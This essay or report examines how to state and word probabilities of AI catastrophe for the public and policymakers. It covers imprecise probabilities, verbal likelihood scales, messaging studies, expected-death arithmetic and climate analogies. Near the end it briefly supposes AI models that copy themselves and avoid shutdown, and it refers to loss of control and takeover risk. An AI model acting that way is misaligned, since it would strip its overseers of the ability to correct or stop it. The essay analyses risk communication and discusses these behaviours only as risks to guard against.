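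The method also doesn't make experts better informed. They still have to put numbers on things they barely understand, and they have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. Lohn knew of no earlier attempt to apply these measures to AI risk, and values them mainly as a clearer way to think and communicate. But a high Plausibility figure could easily mislead the public. A headline saying that an AI catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" would frighten readers, even though the figure mostly reflects how little is known.

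In the most useful part of the brief, which needs no mathematics, Lohn recommends that policymakers who ask for the probability of a catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it.

### Ranges, conditions and confidence

A range is easier to explain than a triplet. If someone gives a range without choosing one figure within it, statisticians call it an imprecise probability. The chance of rolling a star on the half-hidden die is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the unseen sides. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lower and upper limits of such a range once an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who disagree. The writer should also explain what the ends of a range mean. "Between 1% and 20%" might cover every figure that a reasonable person could defend, or only the figures that one forecaster considers likely.

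Someone who has to bet needs a single figure, even if they also have a range. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the chance of a disaster is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her whole approach is wrong and the true figure is 10%. For a bet, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. She should report both this figure and the range, because the range shows that further research could cut the figure a hundredfold or raise it tenfold.

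Conditional estimates state what we don't know as an explicit assumption. If all the unseen sides are blank, the chance of a star is 1/6, and if they all have stars, it is 4/6. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a project that does something similar for AI. It breaks the ways AI could cause disaster into a tree, and users set their own probabilities and see how much the total changes when they alter an assumption.

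Conditions matter especially when people can prevent the harm. If astronomers were sure of deflecting every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but only because they were going to act. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this example and noted that AI is harder, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, so there is no clear case of "doing nothing". A forecaster should therefore say which precautions she expects.

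A writer can also give a probability with a separate rating of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts:

- how reliable the available evidence is
- how widely reasonable people's estimates vary
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study

Their examples come from intelligence work. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor for military use. But they could not find the rest of a weapons programme and told President George W. Bush that they had low confidence in its existence. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, and spies could still learn more, so he did not attack. In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers were less sure that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan than the analysts had been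 about the reactor. The CIA officer leading the search said 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. But the advisers had run out of practical ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave, so Obama ordered the raid.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, such as a raid to free hostages who had a 60% or 75% chance of being in a certain building. They randomly varied the probability and what the scenario said about each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' judgements. Learning that the estimate might change with further study had about twice as much effect on their willingness to wait as on any of their other answers. The experiment shows that officials notice these distinctions, but it doesn't show that noticing them leads to better decisions.

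For AI, the third part is often the most useful to report. Years of research may barely change a p(doom), as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it looked for questions that might narrow the disagreement between its two groups. But a new laboratory trial could substantially change an estimate of how much the latest models help novices. Someone who gives both figures should therefore rate them separately.

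### Which form to use

| Form | When it serves best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with a confidence rating | Trials or past cases support the figure, or someone has to bet or set a budget | How often a model breaks its instructions in a particular test |
| Range | Several reasonable methods give different answers | Carlsmith's 1% to 40% |
| Conditional estimate | Most of the uncertainty comes from one assumption, or the reader can affect it | Irving's 50% if someone creates superintelligence |
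| Statement of ignorance | The answer depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice | The chance of extinction from a kind of AI that nobody has designed |

A writer who is unsure whether to give a single number or a range can estimate the probability again by a second, equally defensible method. If the two estimates are within a factor of about two, a single number is fair. If they are further apart, a range is better, unless a single assumption explains the gap, in which case the writer should state that assumption and give a figure for each case. If the estimates differ a thousandfold and nobody can explain why, the writer should say so. These cut-offs are only rules of thumb.

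A speaker who says "I don't know" should also say what is unknown and what would help to find out. They should not conclude from their ignorance that there is nothing to worry about, or that AI development must stop. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that experts can be so hesitant that other people's overstated claims take the place of what the experts know.

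Whether a single number is needed also depends on the decision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Someone who accepts that threshold only has to judge whether the chance is above 1%, and may be able to do so without knowing whether it is 5% or 50%.

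## Wording the estimate for a public audience

A forecaster with a sound estimate can still mislead people by how she words it. In 1990 the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found that speakers preferred to give probabilities in words, while listeners preferred to receive numbers. The listeners' preference is reasonable, because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. A writer can also get every probability right and still give a false picture by her choice of which harms to describe.

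### What "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and the American intelligence agencies both use scales that tie words to percentages. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the IPCC's scale, and *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the American one.

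| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

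A US intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it only "unlikely". The IPCC's probability ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" as well.

Neither scale suits estimates of AI catastrophe. The IPCC uses the same words for 2% and 9%, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%. Calling that "very unlikely" follows the IPCC's scale but makes a 3% chance of everyone dying sound negligible. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a probability range to a word when there is enough information for a range.

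Readers who have never seen the scales do not guess the percentages assigned to each term. In 2009 David Budescu and two colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report. Some participants had no guidance, some could consult the table of percentages, and some saw the percentages inside the sentences. The last group came closest to what the IPCC meant. Budescu, Por and colleagues later extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

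People tend to read words for small probabilities as meaning something more likely than intended. The public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). In European drug leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, but *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took the word to mean about 10%. An official who tries to calm people by calling an AI disaster "very unlikely" may therefore alarm them more than the number would.

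These averages may overstate the confusion in some settings. In 2026 the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski released more than 5,000 people's answers to an online quiz about such phrases, which he describes in *CAPphrase*. Their median estimate for "highly unlikely" was 5%. But they were mostly well-educated volunteers who saw each phrase by itself. People agree less about these words in real sentences, including statements about AI, where their opinion of the subject can affect how they read the words.

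Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) tested several ways of showing 924 people the percentages that the American scale assigns to each phrase. Putting the percentages in brackets after each phrase raised the share of readings that matched the scale from 32% to 66%, while the other methods barely helped. A writer should therefore repeat the number wherever the word appears, rather than define the words once in an appendix. Even with the brackets, about a third of the readings still didn't match the scale, so it is often better to give only the number.

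### "Could", "might" and "high risk"

Many writers on AI say only that something "could" happen. The word covers anything that isn't impossible, as "non-zero chance" does, but few people hear it that way. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed Kucharski's data and found that the median reading of "could happen" was 40%. The middle 80% of answers ranged from 15% to 60%, and the figures for "might happen" were the same.

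"Realistic possibility" produced the widest disagreement of all 19 phrases, though it sounds more exact. The middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%. British intelligence analysts officially use it for a chance of 40–50%, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

Writers should be especially careful about combining "could" with "up to", as in "AI could destroy up to half of all jobs". The only number in that sentence is the worst case, so readers have to guess its probability and will probably guess too high. In experiments by Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, participants saw how often each outcome had occurred and made predictions using words such as "possible". Most of them predicted the most common outcome rather than an extreme one, but they still overestimated its probability.

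"High risk" is also ambiguous. American guidelines on heart disease use it to mean at least a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a legal category that includes non-lethal uses, such as sorting job applications. A reader who learns that an AI model is "high risk" cannot tell whether harm is probable, whether it would be severe, or whether the model just meets an official definition.

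The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an example of careful wording without percentages. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. On loss of control, they describe the disagreement among experts without giving a likelihood. This wording makes the state of the evidence clear and suits a document that has to represent many governments and scientists. But "could not rule out", like "could", is ambiguous, and some readers will think the companies nearly proved the danger while others will think they were being cautious about something remote. A journalist who repeats the phrase should add what the tests found and any available forecast, such as those that Williams, Righetti and colleagues collected for a human-caused epidemic.

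### Ten per cent in a laboratory and on an aircraft

Numbers can mislead as well. In September Axios observed that a laboratory's 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as if it came from an aircraft maker's head of safety. AI researchers know that nobody has counted past cases, and many use 10% to mean that a disaster probably won't happen but is far too likely to ignore. In aviation, as passengers know, engineers count failures. Between 2018 and 2022, about one passenger boarding in 13.7 million worldwide ended in a death from an accident or attack, so a 10% chance of a crash would be more than a million times the normal risk, enough to ground the aircraft.

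If a researcher really believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die, a listener who is appalled has understood her. The listener is wrong only to assume that the figure rests on measurements and will therefore stay about the same. If the researcher just means "I can't rule it out", she should say that and leave out the 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly warn climate scientists never to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

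The IPCC and ODNI both keep likelihood and confidence apart, but they disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It expects its authors to state a likelihood only when confidence is high. For an outcome like extinction from AI, where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they would describe the evidence and the disagreement instead. ODNI lets analysts give a likelihood in which they have little confidence, since a president may have to decide anyway. But it forbids them to state the likelihood and their confidence in the same sentence, because readers could misunderstand it. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is likely but the evidence is weak, or that the analysts doubt it will happen.

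The American approach suits people who have already decided to publish a number. A researcher who believes the 10% could write:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036, and a 90% chance that it does not. This is my own judgement, because there are no past cases to count. I have low confidence in the figure. Other well-informed people put it below 1%, and I would lower mine a lot if researchers found a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do.

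She gives both probabilities because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, although the two mean the same thing. In the last sentence, she tells readers what kind of news should change her mind. She still has to explain how the extinction would happen, but these few lines fit in a short post and would have prevented most of the confusion in September.

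### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often leave out their doubts because they fear people will stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They presented facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. Saying "between 1% and 20%" should therefore reduce trust less than saying "there is a lot of uncertainty about this", and it gives people more information.

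Those experiments concerned facts about the present, and predictions may be different. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that emphasising the uncertainty of projections could reduce trust in some contexts. Playing down uncertainty won more support at first, but the gain could shrink or reverse when scientists had to change a projection. In a 2022 British trial about vaccines, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues found that people who first saw an announcement that sounded certain lost more trust when they then read contradictory evidence.

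Participants in these studies did not read estimates of human extinction, so the findings are only a guide. They suggest that a speaker who admits uncertainty loses a little credibility now but avoids losing more later. This matters most for claims with early deadlines. Someone who confidently predicts that AI will transform the economy by 2028, or that it certainly won't, may have to retract the claim in front of the same audience.

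### Which harms move people

Campaigners want people to act as well as understand. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have failed to create a lasting public movement. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

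A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them rate every message highly.

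Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test is good evidence about which of these 18 messages Americans preferred that autumn. It is weaker evidence about themes, because three messages cover little of what someone could say on a subject. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The method also measures only how strong the messages are relative to one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Nobody had to sign or send anything, so the test did not measure whether the messages led people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own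 job with political action, which is a problem for the study's recommendation of jobs as a theme for mobilisation.

The response to Coxon's warning in September 2026 makes it hard to argue that most people cannot engage with the subject, though the interest may not last.

Trippenbach and colleagues are open about being campaigners who think the public should demand regulation. They measured which messages might produce that demand, but not whether the messages left people with accurate beliefs, so a false message could have scored highest.

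The same caution applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of a March 2026 event at Harvard. Nate Soares gave a short talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and from the audience. Soares and Kestin, who also wrote the study, asked attendees before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

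A rise from 50% to 70% sounds like a larger change than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down |
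|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and nobody asked them again weeks later. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the results suggest that an hour of argument can shift newcomers' views. Their confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which Soares and Kestin take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But newcomers who have heard one main speaker on a question that divides experts have little reason to feel much more certain, and the study measured persuasion, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate became more accurate.

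### Fear, and something to do about it

Most psychological research on frightening messages concerns health. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, frightening messages modestly shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do and that it would help. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, which counts against the claim that warnings of catastrophe make people give up.

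The comparison with AI is limited because an ordinary person can't make a superintelligence safe the way a smoker can stop smoking. People can act only indirectly, such as by writing to a representative or asking an employer how it tests the AI it buys, and a speaker should not exaggerate how much these actions achieve. Messages also worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience, which gives campaigners a reason to overstate both the severity and the likelihood.

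In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a fuller account of what can go wrong when chatbots answer health questions, which didn't say what to do about it. The fuller account reduced trust in the chatbots by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but on average it did not make people more confident about when to rely on one. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, presumably because they could work out what the warning implied. For everyone else, "chatbots sometimes invent doses, so check any dose with a pharmacist" is likely to be more useful than a longer list of dangers.

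### Plain speaking and "doomerism"

Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who fear the worst too often hide it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

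Soares asks speakers to check whether they have plainly stated the main problem and how dire they think it is, but not to be rude or to cause as much alarm as they can. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he objects to people who think the danger is substantial but say that even a tiny chance of it deserves attention. They are understating their own estimate to seem reasonable, which is as much a failure of calibration as exaggerating it.

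He recommends that people who believe it say AI "is your most likely cause of death". This is vivid, but it implies a minimum probability without stating it. Heart disease causes about one death in five in the United States. If AI reduced the share of every other cause in proportion, it would have to cause at least one death in six to be the most likely cause. A speaker who puts the chance at 10% should therefore not use the sentence, and one who puts it at 50% should also state that figure.

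Soares's evidence that bluntness works is thin. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly, but most elected officials declined to comment. He also thinks SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, should have been explicit about extinction. A friend who helped draft it thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial, and Soares concedes that the veto is consistent with both views.

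A reader who shares many of Soares's concerns usefully objected that it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't. People then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and feel less free to ask why. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. Adding "I think" also loses nothing and leaves the listener room to disagree.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei advises people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that politically polarised the subject. He also advises people to acknowledge uncertainty, and says of his own warnings that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

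The first half of that disclaimer is sensible, but the second goes too far. An essay that describes how AI might destroy humanity without indicating how likely that is leaves readers to guess, just as the word "could" does. Amodei could have included his estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei speaks of "autonomy risks" where he could say "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes the warning easier to dismiss for people who would rather not listen. He also disputes Amodei's account of the backlash, which he attributes mainly to companies and investors with money at stake. Neither man offers evidence that would settle what caused it.

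Much of the disagreement about tone comes from disagreement about the size of the risk. Soares expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, while Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, so their honest statements will sound different. Both could state the worst outcome they seriously expect in ordinary words, give its probability, and then say how unsure they are. Soares worries that expressing uncertainty can obscure the warning, as when someone who thinks the danger is around 90% answers hesitantly because colleagues say 25%. That is a good reason to put the main point first, but not to leave out the colleagues' estimate.

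### When emphasis becomes misleading

Writers have to choose which harms to describe, and they can honestly choose ones their readers care about. A union newsletter can cover jobs, and a school can write about children. The choice misleads when readers draw a false conclusion from it that the writer could have prevented.

People who read a vivid story of harm may conclude that the harm is common. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", and explain that such stories work because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of an example. Their main case is Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His death is a legitimate subject for a campaign, but it cannot show how often such cases occur, and a fair account would include what is known about their frequency.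 In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The subject is therefore not marginal, but the estimate does not show how often the chatbot made matters worse, and a writer should say so.

Readers may also misunderstand what they are supporting. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that reduce AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots for teenagers has not agreed to limits on training the largest models. A campaigner can ask for both if the petition mentions both and explains what each measure is for. Soares also objects to giving one reason in place of another, arguing that people can tell when a stated reason doesn't match the real one.

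A speaker can check whether an emphasis is misleading by imagining that the audience later learns how common the harm is and why the speaker emphasized it. If they would feel tricked, the statement needs more context. Reassuring statements can fail this test as easily as warnings. For example, an executive asked about loss of control might tell a true story about an AI helping to diagnose a child's rare disease, which doesn't answer the question.

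## Moving from a probability to a recommendation

Two people can agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the law should pause its development. One may think a pause would remove most of the danger, while the other thinks it would move the work to countries with weaker safeguards. To get from a probability to a recommendation, a speaker also has to say how bad the outcome would be, how much the policy would reduce the risk, what its downsides would be, and how much risk people should accept.

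Forlini complained that Coxon's September warning proposed no legislation and named no project to shut down. A warning can be sound without a remedy, just as an engineer can find a crack in a bridge without knowing how to repair it. But the members of Congress who wanted to pause AI also needed an argument for that remedy, which they could not get from Hubinger's 10% estimate.

### Counting expected deaths

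Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The median expert in the LEAP survey gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A tenth of about 8.3 billion people is 830 million.

0.0008 × 830 million ≈ 0.66 million

0.01 × 830 million = 8.3 million

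Both results are minimums, because the catastrophe could kill more than a tenth of humanity. They are also averages over possible futures in which the catastrophe either kills at least 830 million people or doesn't happen, so 8.3 million is not a predicted death toll.

A policy would save only some of these expected lives. Suppose a rule removes part of the risk but also delays new medicines, and 200,000 people die as a result of the delay. The table uses the two LEAP figures, and the other inputs are invented.

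| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 830,000 | 200,000 | +630,000 |
| 0.08% | 10% | 66,400 | 200,000 | −133,600 |
| 1% | 1% | 83,000 | 200,000 | −117,000 |

The rule is worthwhile only in the first row. It fails in the second because the catastrophe is less likely, and in the third because the rule does little to prevent it. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is

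200,000 / (0.1 × 830 million) ≈ 0.24%

Someone who accepts the other premises therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above 0.24%. A campaigner who publishes a break-even figure also lets opponents see which premise they reject. Often they will reject the assumed share of the risk that the rule would remove, which is hard to estimate and could be negative if the rule drove developers to a country with no oversight.

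### What the multiplication leaves out

A certain loss of 8.3 million people and a 1% chance of losing 830 million have the same expected deaths. Many people would consider the gamble worse, because the world could recover more easily from the smaller loss. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and expected deaths don't include them. Expected deaths also don't show who bears the risk. People who never use AI and own no shares in AI companies would die alongside those who profit, and nobody has asked for their consent.

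The method also gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the harm is vast. Suppose a stranger promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. However sure you are that he is lying, he can name a number of lives large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics, which he called the "dismal theorem". If the probability of worse and worse disasters falls more slowly than the damage grows, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the worst cases outweigh everything else. *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, a BloombergQuint article by Weitzman's co-author on the book *Climate Shock*, accepts the practical conclusion and argues that nobody should gamble on even a small chance of runaway warming. The economist William Nordhaus replied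 that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about how much people would give up to avoid the worst. Taken literally, it would also justify spending almost everything on preventing one disaster, though the same argument could be made for several others.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, as some philosophers suggest, makes the recommendation depend on how people divide up the risk. If a thousand companies each train a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.1%, but with a cut-off of one in 100,000, every company would ignore its own share.

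These puzzles weaken arguments that rely on the size of a harm to justify acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. They are no reason to dismiss a risk of 1% or 0.08%. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any year.

### How much risk is acceptable

In some industries, regulators have already set numerical goals for acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a nuclear plant accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It uses the same percentage for cancer deaths. When the commission adopted these goals in 1986, accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the first goal works out to a risk of about one in 2 million a year.

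Engineers often check simpler targets instead. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, lists these targets. The table compares them with standards for airliners and for dams that the US Army Corps of Engineers manages.

| Hazard | What the standard covers | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Sudden death of someone living near a plant | About 1 in 2 million a year |
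| | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Airliners | Any one type of failure that would be catastrophic | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Dams | Death of the person most at risk | 1 in 10,000 a year |

To compare the LEAP figures with these standards, we need the risk to one person. If a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has a 1% chance of happening, an average person has a 0.1% chance of dying in it. Spread over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, that is about one in 4,500 a year, which is over 400 times the nuclear goal and about twice the dam limit. The 0.08% figure gives a risk of about one in 56,000 a year, which is about 36 times the nuclear goal but well within the dam limit. Someone who says that AI fails "the standards we apply to other technologies"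 therefore has to specify which standard and which estimate they mean.

The comparison is rough, because the LEAP figures are personal judgements and cover all AI, while the nuclear goal covers one plant.

These standards also weren't written for disasters on this scale. The Corps accepts a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a dam failure that kills at least one person, but only one in 10,000 for ten deaths and one in 100,000 for a hundred. If we extended that rule to 830 million deaths, the limit would be about one in 830 billion a year, and nobody could show that any technology met it. The NRC calls even its nuclear figures "goals" rather than limits.

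Someone has to decide what risk of catastrophe from AI is acceptable, and that choice is political as well as technical. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) suggests that climate negotiators start by deciding what risk of the very worst outcome is acceptable. It compares this with the rules that make insurers hold capital against their own ruin. European regulators require enough capital to keep an insurer's yearly chance of ruin to about one in 200. That chance would be far too high for humanity, since customers of a failed insurer can find another one. But legislators who had to name their own figure would find it harder to avoid the decision by using words such as "safe" and "unacceptable".

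### Worst cases in the climate debate

Climate scientists have already argued about how much attention to give the worst case. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) urged researchers to study how warming could lead to societal collapse or human extinction. It argued that the IPCC's reports give warming of 3 °C or more less attention than its likelihood warrants. Planners also need to know the worst cases to rank policies by their worst outcomes, as the minimax criterion requires.

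Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that the worst cases deserve study but already receive too much attention. About half of the scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent IPCC reports were of RCP8.5, a very high-emission scenario, or its successor. They also warned that exaggerated fears can lead to cruel or rash policies. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which helped cause an agricultural and economic crisis.

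*Reply to Burgess et al*, by Kemp and colleagues, argues that understanding an extreme risk does not commit anyone to a dictatorial remedy. Research on nuclear winter, for example, helped campaigners for disarmament. The reply adds that false reassurance can produce dangerous policies too. It compares climate policy to insurance and describes five stages at which disaster could arise, from emissions to society's response. If each stage is 99% safe and independent of the others, the chance of disaster is still about 5%. But the 99% is an assumption, and 99.9% would give about 0.5%, so the example shows how small risks add up but can't be used to estimate the risk of climate disaster.

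In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for climate models dropped the one with the highest emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. They called plausibility a subjective judgement and gave no probabilities. Trump said the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

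*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that researchers designed this climate scenario as a worst case, but many people presented it as "business as usual". This exaggerated the danger, and it can also exaggerate how much policy has achieved. The new medium scenario has 1.7 °C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5. A fairer comparison is with the average of older scenarios without new climate policies, and that difference is only about 0.7 °C. An AI campaigner would similarly exaggerate a law's benefits by measuring them against the worst imaginable future.

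People relied too heavily on this scenario, as Burgess and colleagues argued, but Kemp and colleagues were right that lower emissions would not rule out extreme warming. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4 °C of warming by 2100 at about 2% even in the medium scenario. Harvey (2026) reports in *The worst case climate scenario is gone* that the scientists also retired the best case.

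People who warn about AI should say when they are describing a worst case, and show whether the policy they recommend would still be worthwhile under a milder forecast. Otherwise, if the most extreme prediction fails, opponents can use that to discredit the rest.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore estimates of extinction risk and choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Better-protected software would stop ordinary criminals as well as AI agents. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material could screen their customers, which would make attacks harder with or without AI. Such measures have a low break-even probability because they bring other benefits. But they may not be enough against a superintelligence that can get around ordinary defences, so someone who thinks that danger is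 likely will want further measures.

Amodei wants governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", starting with limited rules and adding stronger ones if the evidence supports them. He argues that regulation can destroy economic value, backfire, and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be necessary, but he would first want better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), Frazier largely agrees but points out that Amodei has a commercial stake in how governments regulate AI. Frazier adds that laws should collect data on whether they work and expire unless legislators renew them. Proposals in Utah and Washington would have made AI companion apps remind users that they were using AI, in some cases every hour, though nobody knew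 whether this would help.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for proof could be fatal, because the decisive evidence may be the catastrophe itself and people will get no second attempt if they lose control of a superintelligence. They call for an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI. Their near-certainty of extinction would justify very large sacrifices. But their policy also assumes that governments could enforce a halt without starting a war, and that secret projects would not continue anyway. Someone who shares their estimate could doubt either assumption and reject the policy.

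Amodei's approach depends on recognising the evidence in time. He could make it more convincing by saying in advance which findings would justify which rules. Kemp and colleagues suggest a similar "tail risk treaty" for the climate, with commitments that become stronger when early-warning signs appear. For AI, governments could agree that if independent testers find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, companies must stop training larger models until they can prevent this behaviour. People could agree on this rule even if they disagree about whether testers will ever find such a model.

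### How much evidence a policy needs

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, made this argument more carefully, writing that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

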